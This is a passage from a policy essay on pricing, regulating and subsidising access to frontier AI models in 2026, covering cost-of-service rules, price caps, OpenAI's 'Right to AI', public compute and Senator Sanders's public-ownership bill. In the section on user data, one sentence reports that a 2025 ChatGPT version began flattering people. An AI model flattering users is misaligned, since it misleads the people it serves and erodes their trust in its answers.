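| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI, approved security users only) | $20 | $100 |

Having a model read 5 million tokens of documents and write 500,000 tokens of analysis would cost $60 with Claude Fable 5.2 and 75 cents with GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model OpenAI lists in its latest generation. Restricted access can also cost more. GPT-6 Cyber is twice the price of GPT-6 Astra, the general model of the same generation, but Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

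Individuals mostly pay by the month. Early in 2026 OpenAI priced its two cheaper ChatGPT plans at $8 and $20 in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three more plans at $100, $200 and $500, and only the last includes the fastest service. The free version of Anthropic's Claude does not include Fable, and subscribers to the $20 Pro plan have to buy extra credits to use it. The Max plan, which costs $100 according to Anthropic, lets subscribers use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable.

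The developers set all these prices themselves. Anthropic tells customers that it may change its prices at its discretion, and the price of Gemini 4 Carbon doubled on 1 December, when a promotion ended. The European Commission's WhatsApp order in June came close to setting a price, but it concerned a messaging service, not a model.

The cost of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) reports that a newer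 OpenAI model matched that score less than 18 months later, and *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) puts that model's cost at $0.0004 a question. This fall of more than 700-fold is far from typical, since a rate of 13-fold a year would have cut the cost only about 45-fold in that time.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier estimates of about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that Epoch's figure is not an average price.

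The price of the newest model, however, fell and then rose again. OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million tokens read in early 2025, and GPT-5 cost $1.25 that August. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 cost $1.75, 40% more than the model before it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here*. GPT-6 Astra cost $10, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8. Part of the rise probably reflects a new, more expensive class of model, because OpenAI still sells GPT-6.2 Sol for $2. But a customer who always wants the best model now pays nearly as much per token as in early 2025, even though the ability of early 2025 now costs almost nothing. If access to superintelligence matters because users compete with each other, the price of the best model is more important than the price of a fixed level of ability.

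### How cost-of-service regulation works

The usual American method is cost-of-service regulation. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* describes it as "one big division problem", with the company's costs on top and its sales underneath:

Required revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × undepreciated capital)

Price = required revenue ÷ units sold

Customers pay for operating costs, such as fuel and wages, without a markup. Depreciation spreads the cost of a long-lasting asset over its useful life. The company's profit comes from the allowed return, a percentage that the regulator lets it earn on the part of its investment that customers have not yet paid back.

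For an AI developer, the main asset would be the trained model. In this invented example, a company spends $10 billion on training and writes the cost off over two years. Serving 2 quadrillion tokens a year costs it another $4 billion in computing and electricity, which rises and falls with use. The regulator allows a 10% return on the training cost not yet written off at the start of each year. The first column shows the price in the first year, and each of the other columns changes one assumption.

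| | Original case | Half the use | Model lasts one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving cost | $4bn | $2bn | $4bn |
| Depreciation | $5bn | $5bn | $10bn |
| Return (10% of $10bn) | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Required revenue | $10bn | $8bn | $15bn |
| Tokens sold | 2 quadrillion | 1 quadrillion | 2 quadrillion |
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $8 | $7.50 |

The price therefore depends heavily on forecasts of how much customers will use the model and how long it will be before a better one replaces it. If customers use it half as much as the regulator expected, the price of each token has to cover twice as much of the training cost. If a better model makes it obsolete after a year, customers have to repay the whole $10 billion in that year. Power companies also have to forecast demand, and higher demand can lower prices. North Dakota had the fastest growth in electricity demand of any US state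 between 2019 and 2024 and also the steepest fall in retail prices, because it had spare grid capacity and surplus generation. Obsolescence is a much worse problem for AI than for electricity, since an electrical transformer doesn't lose its value when someone invents a better one.

In the original case, $2 of the $5 price covers the cost of serving another million tokens, which economists call the marginal cost, and the other $3 pays for training. A student willing to pay at most $3 for a million tokens goes without, even though serving that student would cost the company only $2. But if the regulator sets the price at $2, the company falls $6 billion short in the first year, and no investor will fund its next model. According to American Affairs, the economist and regulator Alfred Kahn remarked on this conflict between what utility regulators do and what economic theory recommends.

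A regulator can handle the gap in several ways. Taxpayers could cover the $6 billion, which would make access cheap for everyone but leave the developer dependent on public money. The company could charge a fixed fee as well as $2 per million tokens. With 100 million subscribers, the fee would be $5 a month, which most people in rich countries could easily afford but which would be a bad deal for those who rarely use the service. Or the company could charge more to customers who are least put off by higher prices. OpenAI may already do some of this. It charges three times the standard rate for the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra service and 40% less than standard for work that can wait up to eight hours, although faster service also costs more to provide.

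The $2 figure also depends on the company having spare computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says demand for AI chips continues to exceed supply. When every chip is busy, serving one customer means turning another away, so the true cost of a token is what the other customer would have paid for it, and a price of $2 would produce queues.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The traditional reason for regulating a company's prices is that it has a natural monopoly, meaning one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. The invented company shows why AI might qualify. With no competitor, it needs $10 billion from customers in its first year. If a second company trained an equally expensive model and took half the customers, each would need $8 billion, so customers would have to pay $16 billion in total for the same number of tokens.

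Narechania made this argument in a 2022 article, *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*. Training is expensive and answering a question is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as a company serves more people. The company with the most users also collects the most data, which it can use to improve its model and attract more users. Goldstein and Salib dispute both claims in their *Minnesota Law Review* essay. They also dispute that the small number of leading developers is a sign of trouble.

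They accept that training a model costs a lot and answering queries with it costs little, but they argue that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the cost of serving ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion, and OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at more than $13 billion. In a market that large, several companies can afford to train a model.

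This argument is persuasive about the final training run, but a developer also pays for research, failed experiments and work on the next model, and none of these costs rise with the number of questions users ask. Goldstein and Salib themselves attribute the leading companies' losses largely to such investment. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The estimate includes the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't show how much of the spending is fixed, but it suggests that a newcomer would need far more than $1 billion to compete for the lead.

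However, a newcomer may not need to lead. Goldstein and Salib's best argument is that following the leader is cheap. The computing cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a model nearly as good as the best can cost a small fraction as much. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 cost a little over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for the weaker GPT-4 (neither figure includes the earlier research). Goldstein and Salib write that if the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, the railways would not have been an especially harmful monopoly, because a competitor could soon have built a second line for much less.

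The evidence on followers is mixed. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the gap between open-weight and closed models widened again in 2025 after briefly closing. Tabarrok adds that the leading companies' models also keep getting cheaper at every level of ability, which makes them harder for a follower to undercut. Another OpenAI model, for example, made the 75% score on the science exam hundreds of times cheaper to achieve.

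Goldstein and Salib seem to be right about user data under current methods. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Progress depends more on good practice problems than on a large number of users. Training too much on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of ChatGPT began to flatter people. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data might matter again if models have to learn physical trades by guiding people through real jobs.

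The leading companies compete hard. In March 2026, the top models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers, according to Stanford HAI. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer a model rated 22 points higher about 53% of the time. Anthropic's own results table for Fable 5.2 shows Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on a test of business tasks. Large shifts in market share since 2023 suggest that customers can switch, and many use several models because each is better at different things.

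Goldstein and Salib's evidence on prices has held up less well. They cite the eightfold drop in price from o3 to GPT-5, but OpenAI has since reversed almost all of that drop at the top of its range. This doesn't prove that OpenAI has market power, since the new models do much more and may cost more to run. But their case now rests on the price of older abilities, where competition is clearly strong.

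They would oppose price regulation even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, because a regulator who sets a price must also define the product, and nobody knows which approach to AI will work best. Letting several companies make expensive bets on different approaches wastes money on duplicate training, but it also shows which approach works best. They imagine that in 2045 four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and competition holds their profits to about 1% of revenue, which would leave a regulator almost no room to cut prices.

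For models on sale in late 2026, Goldstein and Salib have the stronger argument. The case for treating cloud computing or chips as a public utility is better, partly because an hour on a particular chip is much easier to price than an answer from a model. Goldstein and Salib themselves say that the cloud and chip markets look substantially more concentrated, although they are unsure whether this will last. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips, which compete with Nvidia's, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

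### Quality, padded costs and delay

Unlike kilowatt-hours, which are the same whoever generates them, tokens from different models can differ enormously in value. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the company trained the model to finish tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries, so a higher price per token can still mean a lower price per task. If a regulator fixed the price per token, a monopolist could raise its income by letting the model use more tokens than a task needs. It could also cut its costs by switching to a weaker model without telling customers.

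Regulators could set a price per completed task instead, but they would need a reliable test of whether the model had done the task well. Stanford HAI reports that tests designed to challenge AI for years now last only months. A company whose income depended on a particular test would also have a strong incentive to train its model for that test.

Cost-of-service regulation can also reward waste. A utility earns a return on the capital it invests, so it makes more by investing more, as long as the allowed return exceeds the cost of raising the money. American Affairs calls this a "spend more, make more" system and criticizes utilities with flat demand for keeping their profits growing by finding new things to build. If the hypothetical AI company spent another $1 billion on training, it would recover the whole sum from customers, earn an extra $100 million in the first year, and add 30 cents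 to the price of a million tokens.

Regulators can refuse to let a utility charge customers for imprudent spending, and they know roughly what a power line should cost. Judging whether a failed $1 billion training run was reckless or a sensible experiment is much harder, and the people best able to do it mostly work for AI companies. Setting prices this way would also encourage ever larger training runs by guaranteeing developers a profit on them, which would especially concern anyone worried about safety.

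Delay is another problem. Regulators set a utility's prices in a rate case, a formal proceeding where the company presents its costs and customers' representatives challenge them. If a rate case for AI took ten months and costs fell 13-fold a year, the cost of a given level of performance would fall about 8.5-fold before the decision. If costs fell only fivefold a year, it would still fall nearly fourfold. The regulator would then approve a price several times what a competitor would charge, if there were one. Faster hearings would help, but they would give the regulator less time to look for inflated costs.

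### Price caps

A price cap avoids some of these problems. The regulator sets a maximum price and a formula for changing it, then keeps the formula in place for several years. Britain did this when it privatised its telephone company in 1984, letting average prices for the main services rise each year by inflation minus three percentage points. The company keeps any savings beyond what the formula requires, so it has no reason to inflate its costs, and the regulator doesn't need to examine every purchase.

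The formula requires a forecast of how fast costs will fall, and the available estimates for AI are too far apart. If costs fell fivefold each year, the regulator would have to cut the cap by 80% annually. If they fell 13-fold, it would have to cut the cap by 92%. The difference compounds. If the regulator assumed the slower rate and costs fell at the faster one, the cap would be nearly seven times too high after two years. If it assumed the faster rate and costs fell at the slower one, the company would by then be selling at about 15% of its cost and would presumably stop selling.

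A cap also gives the company more reason to reduce quality, since it keeps whatever it saves. And a cap only works on a product that already has a price, so a developer could retire the capped model and release a slightly different one at a new price. Regulators could prevent this by requiring developers to keep selling an old model under the cap for a set period. That would protect businesses that had built products on the model, but it would not make the newest one affordable.

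### If one company had the only superintelligence

Goldstein and Salib's case against regulation would fail if competitors could no longer catch up within months. This could happen if a superintelligence improved itself too quickly, or if a government, for safety reasons, allowed only one project to build such a system. Customers would then have no substitute, and the developer could charge almost as much as the system was worth to them. The argument for controlling its prices would be far stronger than it is today, though the technical problems would remain.

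A price limit alone would not be enough, because the owner could decline to sell. If a superintelligence could design medicines or trade shares better than anyone else, its owner might earn much more by using it than by selling tokens at $5 per million. American utilities generally accept a legal obligation to serve customers at the approved rates in return for their monopoly. The owner of a superintelligence would have to accept a similar obligation, including a limit on how much of the computing power it could reserve for its own use.

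Somebody would also have to ration access. If the regulated price were $5 and businesses were willing to pay $500, they would ask for far more tokens than the company could produce, and whoever received them would get something worth far more than they paid. American Affairs recommends auctioning grid capacity for data centres, which is also scarce, and using any surplus to reduce other customers' bills. An auction of superintelligent computing power could likewise return its profits to the public. But, as with Meta's proposed auction, the richest bidders could take the largest share, so a government that cared about who used superintelligence would have to reserve some supply for everyone else.

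The regulator would be at a severe disadvantage because utility commissions already rely on companies for information about their costs, and this company could also have a superintelligence prepare its accounts and argue its case. Goldstein and Salib's advice to do nothing for now is reasonable while competition lasts, but a commission that started work only after one company had pulled far ahead might be too late. Congress could pass a law in advance that took effect only if a developer stayed ahead of every competitor for, say, a year. Such a law would need a better measure of that lead than the tests available in 2026.

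## OpenAI's "Right to AI" and publicly funded access

A regulator can stop a company from overcharging, but some people cannot afford even a fair price, and they will go without unless someone else pays. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", with 20 ideas for preparing for superintelligence. One of them is a "Right to AI". (Another is a public wealth fund that would pay citizens a share of the gains.)

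OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* sums up the right as treating access to AI as "essential infrastructure", with affordable, widespread availability and training. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI compares this to campaigns for literacy and to bringing electricity and the internet to remote places. The right is meant for everyone, but the paper singles out schools, libraries and underserved communities. OpenAI mentions free or low-cost options but doesn't say how much use they should include or how good the model should be. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, reads the section as inviting governments to subsidise access, but OpenAI has not proposed a budget.

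The right does not extend to the strongest systems. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes a passage stating that "some systems may need to be controlled for safety" and that taking part in the economy should depend on having useful, affordable AI, not the most powerful models. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote in *To get AI right, it should be a right* that the right did not mean "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". OpenAI could therefore fully honour the Right to AI while restricting a superintelligence to itself and a few approved customers.

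### Who would owe the duty?

OpenAI's proposed "Right to AI" does not oblige anyone to provide AI or let a court or official enforce access to it, whereas a legal right normally does both. If OpenAI closed the free version of ChatGPT, its users could not cite the Right to AI in court. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

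Lehane compares access to AI with public education, the minimum wage and social security. Each of these became a right when lawmakers decided who had to provide it, and that decision is missing for AI. American states must run schools, employers must pay the minimum wage, and people who are refused can sue or appeal. Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (2026), in *Access to Generative AI*, describe how access to a technology often starts as a privilege and becomes a right once people without it can no longer take a meaningful part in society. That is a plausible account of when legislators ought to act, but the right would still depend on them passing a law.

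A legal right to AI would also require rules for people who misuse the service. If a developer closed someone's account, that person could demand reasons and an appeal. Developers might find this obligation less attractive than the slogan "Right to AI". Manila Bulletin's *Make access to AI a human right* (2025) goes further and proposes remedies when AI causes harm, protection against surveillance, and a right to opt out and reach a human.

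Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has made the most concrete proposal for a legal entitlement. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Frazier (2026) proposes that Congress guarantee every American a "Token Floor", a monthly allocation of tokens to spend on any certified AI model. The Treasury would buy the tokens in bulk from certified AI companies. A new AI Access Fund would pay for them, either through a charge on the revenue of large frontier developers or by redirecting money from the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and broadband service.

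Frazier does not say how big the allocation should be, and the cost depends heavily on its size and on which model people choose. If each of about 340 million Americans had a model read a million tokens and write 100,000 every month, the monthly cost per person at early December list prices would be $12 with Claude Fable 5.2 and 15 cents with GPT-6 Luna. That comes to about $49 billion a year for Fable and $600 million for Luna. Bulk discounts would reduce both figures, and many people would not use their full allowance. But the Universal Service Fund has paid out only around $8 billion a year recently, which is enough to give everyone a basic model but far too little for a frontier one. Redirecting its money would also hurt some of the people Frazier wants to help, because they need an internet connection to use their tokens.

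In 2024, Sam Altman suggested a more ambitious version he called Universal Basic Compute, in which everyone would get a monthly share of GPT-7, then a hypothetical future model. Frazier objects that this would leave a single private company in control, whereas his tokens would work with any certified provider. But one advantage of Altman's idea over the Right to AI is that it would give people a share of what was presumably meant to be a leading model.

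### Accounts, computing power and public models

The simplest way to lower a user's cost is to give them a free account. ChatGPT had a billion users in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and Lehane wrote a year earlier that most people who used OpenAI's products did so through free tiers. These free tiers are by far the largest existing scheme, and they need no public money. OpenAI has also offered ChatGPT free to 100,000 scientists. The Next Web treats that offer as a commercial strategy to attract users, made possible by falling computing costs. A company that gives accounts away also decides how good the model is, how much people can use it and how long the offer lasts.

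Governments could pay for better access to AI. In a submission to the White House's science office, OpenAI recommended a "National Frontier AI Access Allocation" to give researchers at universities, national laboratories and nonprofits enough access to advanced AI to run sustained experiments. This would provide more advanced AI than the Right to AI does, but only to researchers, and much of the money would presumably go to companies like OpenAI.

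Another approach is to subsidise computing power so that people can run or train their own models. CaliforniaCompute, a coalition that campaigns for public computing in California, lists several such programmes.

| Programme | Size | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot (United States) | Equivalent to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Researchers |
| Empire AI (New York State) | $400 million | A consortium of universities |
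| AI Research Resource (United Kingdom) | £300 million | UK-based researchers |
| EuroHPC (European Union) | €7 billion for 2021–2027, with 15 "AI factories" by 2026 | Researchers, free of charge |
| CalCompute (California) | Still at the planning stage | For the plan to settle |

The American pilot has less than seven times the computing power that a single data centre serving Chinese companies can have before the November chip rule starts to restrict it. The coalition considers the pilot too small for the country's research needs, and that seems right if hundreds of research groups have to share it.

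California's SB 53 provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill notes that this happens only "upon appropriation", meaning once legislators fund it. According to CaliforniaCompute, the 14-member consortium must report by 1 January 2027. The cluster is supposed to come with staff who can run it and train its users. That support is important. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that publishing a model's weights does little for researchers who lack the computing power to run it, and that poor documentation can also hold them back. A restaurant owner with a legal problem would get nothing from the cluster unless somebody built a usable product on it.

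A government can also develop the model itself. Public AI Network (2024), a group that promotes this idea, says the service should be free or sold at cost, the public should have ultimate control, and nobody should be able to take it private later. The network argues that a public option would also restrain private companies, because customers could leave for a cheap alternative. Switzerland has built something close to this. In September 2025, its two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with public weights and training data. Anyone can download it, but it was well behind the best commercial models when it was released.

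Keeping a public model at the frontier would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 is larger than EuroHPC's entire seven-year budget. Goldstein and Salib argue that private competitors can follow the leaders at a much lower cost. A government could do the same, and a model six months or a year old would be good enough for most everyday purposes. But the government would then be providing a basic level of access, as OpenAI proposes.

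Under all three approaches, a subsidy that only increases demand will push up prices or lengthen queues when chips are scarce. According to a position paper described in Help Net Security's *Should AI access be treated as a civil right across generations?*, limits on energy, networks and computing power will reduce people's access over time unless companies change how they deliver AI. Paying for more data centres would help, though not quickly.

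### Is a basic level enough?

The fairness argument for a guaranteed minimum starts with people who have to deal with AI whether or not they use it. Frazier imagines Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer uses it to deny her claim, and a competitor uses it to undercut her prices. Maria has only a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. *Manila Bulletin* argues more generally that people judged by these systems need tools to "understand and answer back". It adds that the harm of exclusion compounds, since children without AI learn less and workers without it earn less.

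Another argument for broad access is that societies are more resilient when many people hold power. Altman and Pachocki (2026) take this view in *Built for broad benefit* and want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person at most tasks). Their view supports a generous minimum level of access and fits poorly with reserving the best systems for a few people.

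Basic access to AI is clearly valuable when one person's gain is not another's loss. For example, a patient who uses AI to understand a diagnosis benefits just as much if a neighbour has a better model. The value of basic access is less clear when people use AI against each other.

Anthropic tested this on a small scale in December 2025. Its *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Each agent had a budget of $100, and the employees could not intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

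People whose agent was Opus got better deals. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, with an average price of about $20. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. One seller got $65 for a broken bicycle with Opus as the agent, and $38 from the same buyer with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

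Participants represented by Haiku mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated deals made by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If this is typical, people with a weak agent won't complain or switch to a better one, because they won't know they are getting worse deals.

The experiment was small, and the volunteers all worked for one company, which sells the stronger model at a higher price. No group bargained for themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether a weak agent is better than none. Still, the results suggest that giving everybody some AI will not by itself make bargaining fair.

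Basic access may do more good in court, at least in simple cases. Tenants often face a landlord's lawyer without a lawyer of their own. A modest model can tell a tenant when to appear, what to file and whether the landlord gave the required notice. Even a much better model cannot help the landlord make an invalid notice valid. Frazier cites a Stanford study in which law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' answers 75% of the time, so AI can already give good legal help. Markovic, in *Equal Justice and Generative AI*, agrees that AI will become a more important source of legal help for poor people but considers the optimists' view too simple.

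A stronger AI system gives a bigger advantage in more complicated legal cases. A company with a huge AI budget could search millions of documents, test hundreds of arguments and file motions faster than a person with a monthly AI allowance could answer them. That person would still be better off with basic AI than with none, but they could be worse off than they are now, when both sides rely on human lawyers limited by fatigue and hourly fees.

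OpenAI's principle that participation need not depend on the most powerful models is therefore reasonable for learning, translation and much medical advice, but much less convincing for bargaining, litigation, trading and politics. Superintelligence would put people with weaker systems at a greater disadvantage if its owner could reliably outwit them. Lehane says that the AI to which people have a right should keep getting better, but it could improve every year and still fall further behind the most powerful models.

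A better guarantee would define the minimum relative to the frontier, for example by promising everyone a model no more than six months old. Such a promise might be dangerous for models that can help design a virus, and if progress were very fast, a six-month lag would be too long. Equal access within particular institutions looks more practical. A court could offer both sides the same model and the same number of tokens, just as it gives them the same time to speak. Rich litigants would still prepare their cases with a better model unless the court could prevent it.

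### OpenAI's interest and its record

OpenAI stands to earn money from a right to AI, since governments that subsidise access will buy some of it from OpenAI. The company is fairly open about this. Its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes cheaper and more widely used AI as part of both its mission and the "economic engine" of its business. Salvaggio calls the April paper a "policymercial" and notes that the section on access moves straight from schools and libraries to a request for more energy infrastructure to power AI.

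A proposal that benefits its author can still be good policy. Rural electrification, for example, benefited both power companies and farmers. The design of the subsidy matters more than the motive, particularly whether people can spend it with any supplier. Lehane called for letting users switch easily between AI services and take their data with them, which would reduce OpenAI's hold on subsidised customers.

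The company's record on legislation is harder to reconcile with the paper. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047 and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. The bill would have required outside audits and incident reports and created an earlier version of CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The April paper recommends audits, incident reports and wider access. Salvaggio considers this hypocritical, though he allows that OpenAI may have objected to regulation by a state or to the details of the bill. OpenAI's opposition to a long safety bill is also weak evidence that it opposed CalCompute.

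Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI has accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, the bill that revived CalCompute. Calvin also criticised Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law. The committee's biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Even so, Calvin called the paper "a real improvement" on the company's earlier documents. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment was harsher, arguing that changes this large will not happen without hard political work, and that proposing them without doing that work provides cover for "regulatory nihilism". He wants the industry to spend its lobbying money on getting such policies passed.

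OpenAI replies that the paper was meant to start a discussion, and the paper names OpenAI among the firms in which the gains from AI might concentrate. The company has since supported some binding rules. In May, OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility* endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which resembles the California and New York laws but also requires independent audits. This is a real change from OpenAI's position on SB 1047, but SB 315 concerns safety and doesn't give anyone a right to use AI.

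In August OpenAI awarded $1 million, plus up to $1 million in API credits, to 14 independent projects. Two deal with the Right to AI. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels research centre, will try to turn the idea into a practical framework. Brazil's national mathematics institute will study what researchers need besides access, including engineers, training and local computing power, and what it would cost. Both are due to report in 2027.

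## Senator Sanders's bill for half-public ownership of AI companies

On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill to make the American public half-owner of every large AI company. The federal government would get half of each company's shares, with their voting rights, for free. Free accounts and token allowances, by contrast, would leave the companies' present owners in charge. Congress could use the dividends from the government's shares for yearly payments to everyone in the country.

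### A tax paid in shares

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) calls the transfer a tax, but companies would pay it in newly created shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. Someone who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The company would have to issue matching shares in each class, so founders whose shares carry extra votes could not keep control by giving the government shares with fewer votes.

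Sanders describes the tax as one-time, but a company would owe more shares whenever it issued stock, including stock for its employees. This would keep the public's stake at half but make raising money more expensive. If a company sold $10 billion of new shares to investors, it would have to give the fund an equal number of shares. That would shift about $5 billion of value from the existing private shareholders to the public. Developers that pay for training by selling shares would face this cost repeatedly.

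The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. The definition covers data centres, the chips inside them, advanced robots, and models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. A company would owe nothing until it crossed the threshold, when it would have to give up half its shares, so a growing start-up would have good reason to stay small. A new developer that built a superintelligence and sold nothing would also avoid the tax. OpenAI and Anthropic could not avoid it that way, because they already sell far more than $200 million a year and withdrawing their products would not get their shares back.

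Companies with other lines of business would have only 90 days to split off their AI operations. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, took almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982, and it had clearer internal boundaries than Google, whose search engine now runs partly on its AI models. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that the rule would also undo Elon Musk's merger of xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX.

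### Who would cast the public's votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, vote its shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, says the nominees would come from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress". Under the bill, the Senate majority leader would supply the names for four seats and the Speaker of the House for three. No party could hold more than four seats, but a party that controlled both chambers and the White House could pick every member, including the independents.

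All seven members would begin five-year terms at about the same time, so one president would fill the whole commission. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The Trump administration has fought similar protections at other agencies, so the commissioners may be less independent than the bill intends. At an event in June, an interviewer asked Sanders about Trump's interest in a public stake. Sanders said he had no great confidence that Trump would do the right thing, according to Common Dreams.

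The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The list does not include affordable access or equal treatment of customers. A commissioner could argue that expensive AI hurts workers, but the text offers at least as much support for raising prices to keep a company solvent.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

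Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that 5% of this each year could pay every American more than $1,000. That 5% would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,029 for each of 340 million people.

The $7 trillion estimate is harder to check because the senator's office does not list the companies it covers. If the fund's half is worth $7 trillion, the companies must be worth a combined $14 trillion. Newsday (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, and half of three developers that size would supply about a fifth of the fund. Most of the fund would have to come from chip makers, data centres and the AI divisions of the largest technology companies. The estimate also uses share prices from before the bill, and investors would probably pay less for a company whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit.

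The larger difficulty is getting cash from the shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. (The bill is slightly looser, since it only bars payouts that would require a sale.) Private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get $350 billion. Large American companies have recently paid dividends of little more than 1% of their market value.

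| Assumption | Cash for the fund each year | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate, 5% of $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| 5%, after the companies lose half their value | $175 billion | $515 |
| Dividends of 1% on $7 trillion | $70 billion | $206 |
| No dividends | None | None |

The outcome in the last row is a real possibility for the developers. Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, reports that when Sanders was asked what would happen if the companies kept making no profit, he answered, "We will see what happens." He added that the public could not lose money on shares it had not bought. The public would indeed pay nothing for the shares, but if Congress came to rely on the dividends for housing or health care, a crash would cause a budget shortfall. Some Americans would also lose money in the original transfer, because many own shares in companies such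 as Nvidia through their retirement savings.

Even a profitable company might pay no dividend. Its directors decide whether to declare one, and if they thought the company was close to superintelligence, they might prefer to spend everything on computing power.

### What half the votes could change

A public stake can provide a share of the money, a say in decisions, or both. Non-voting shares would provide only money, while a "golden share" can give a government a veto over certain decisions but almost no money. Sanders wants both money and control, though some supporters care more about control. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) quotes the policy researcher Todd Tucker, who considers democratic control of the technology a bigger reason for public shareholding than revenue.

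The commission would have to influence access and prices through the company's board. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, but do not set such policies themselves. The commission's representatives on the board could press for cheap accounts for schools, published criteria for early access, or a limit on how much computing power the company kept for itself. The bill would protect them from lawsuits if these policies reduced profits, provided the policies served one of the commission's goals. This could make a difference at a company whose other directors worried mainly about investors.

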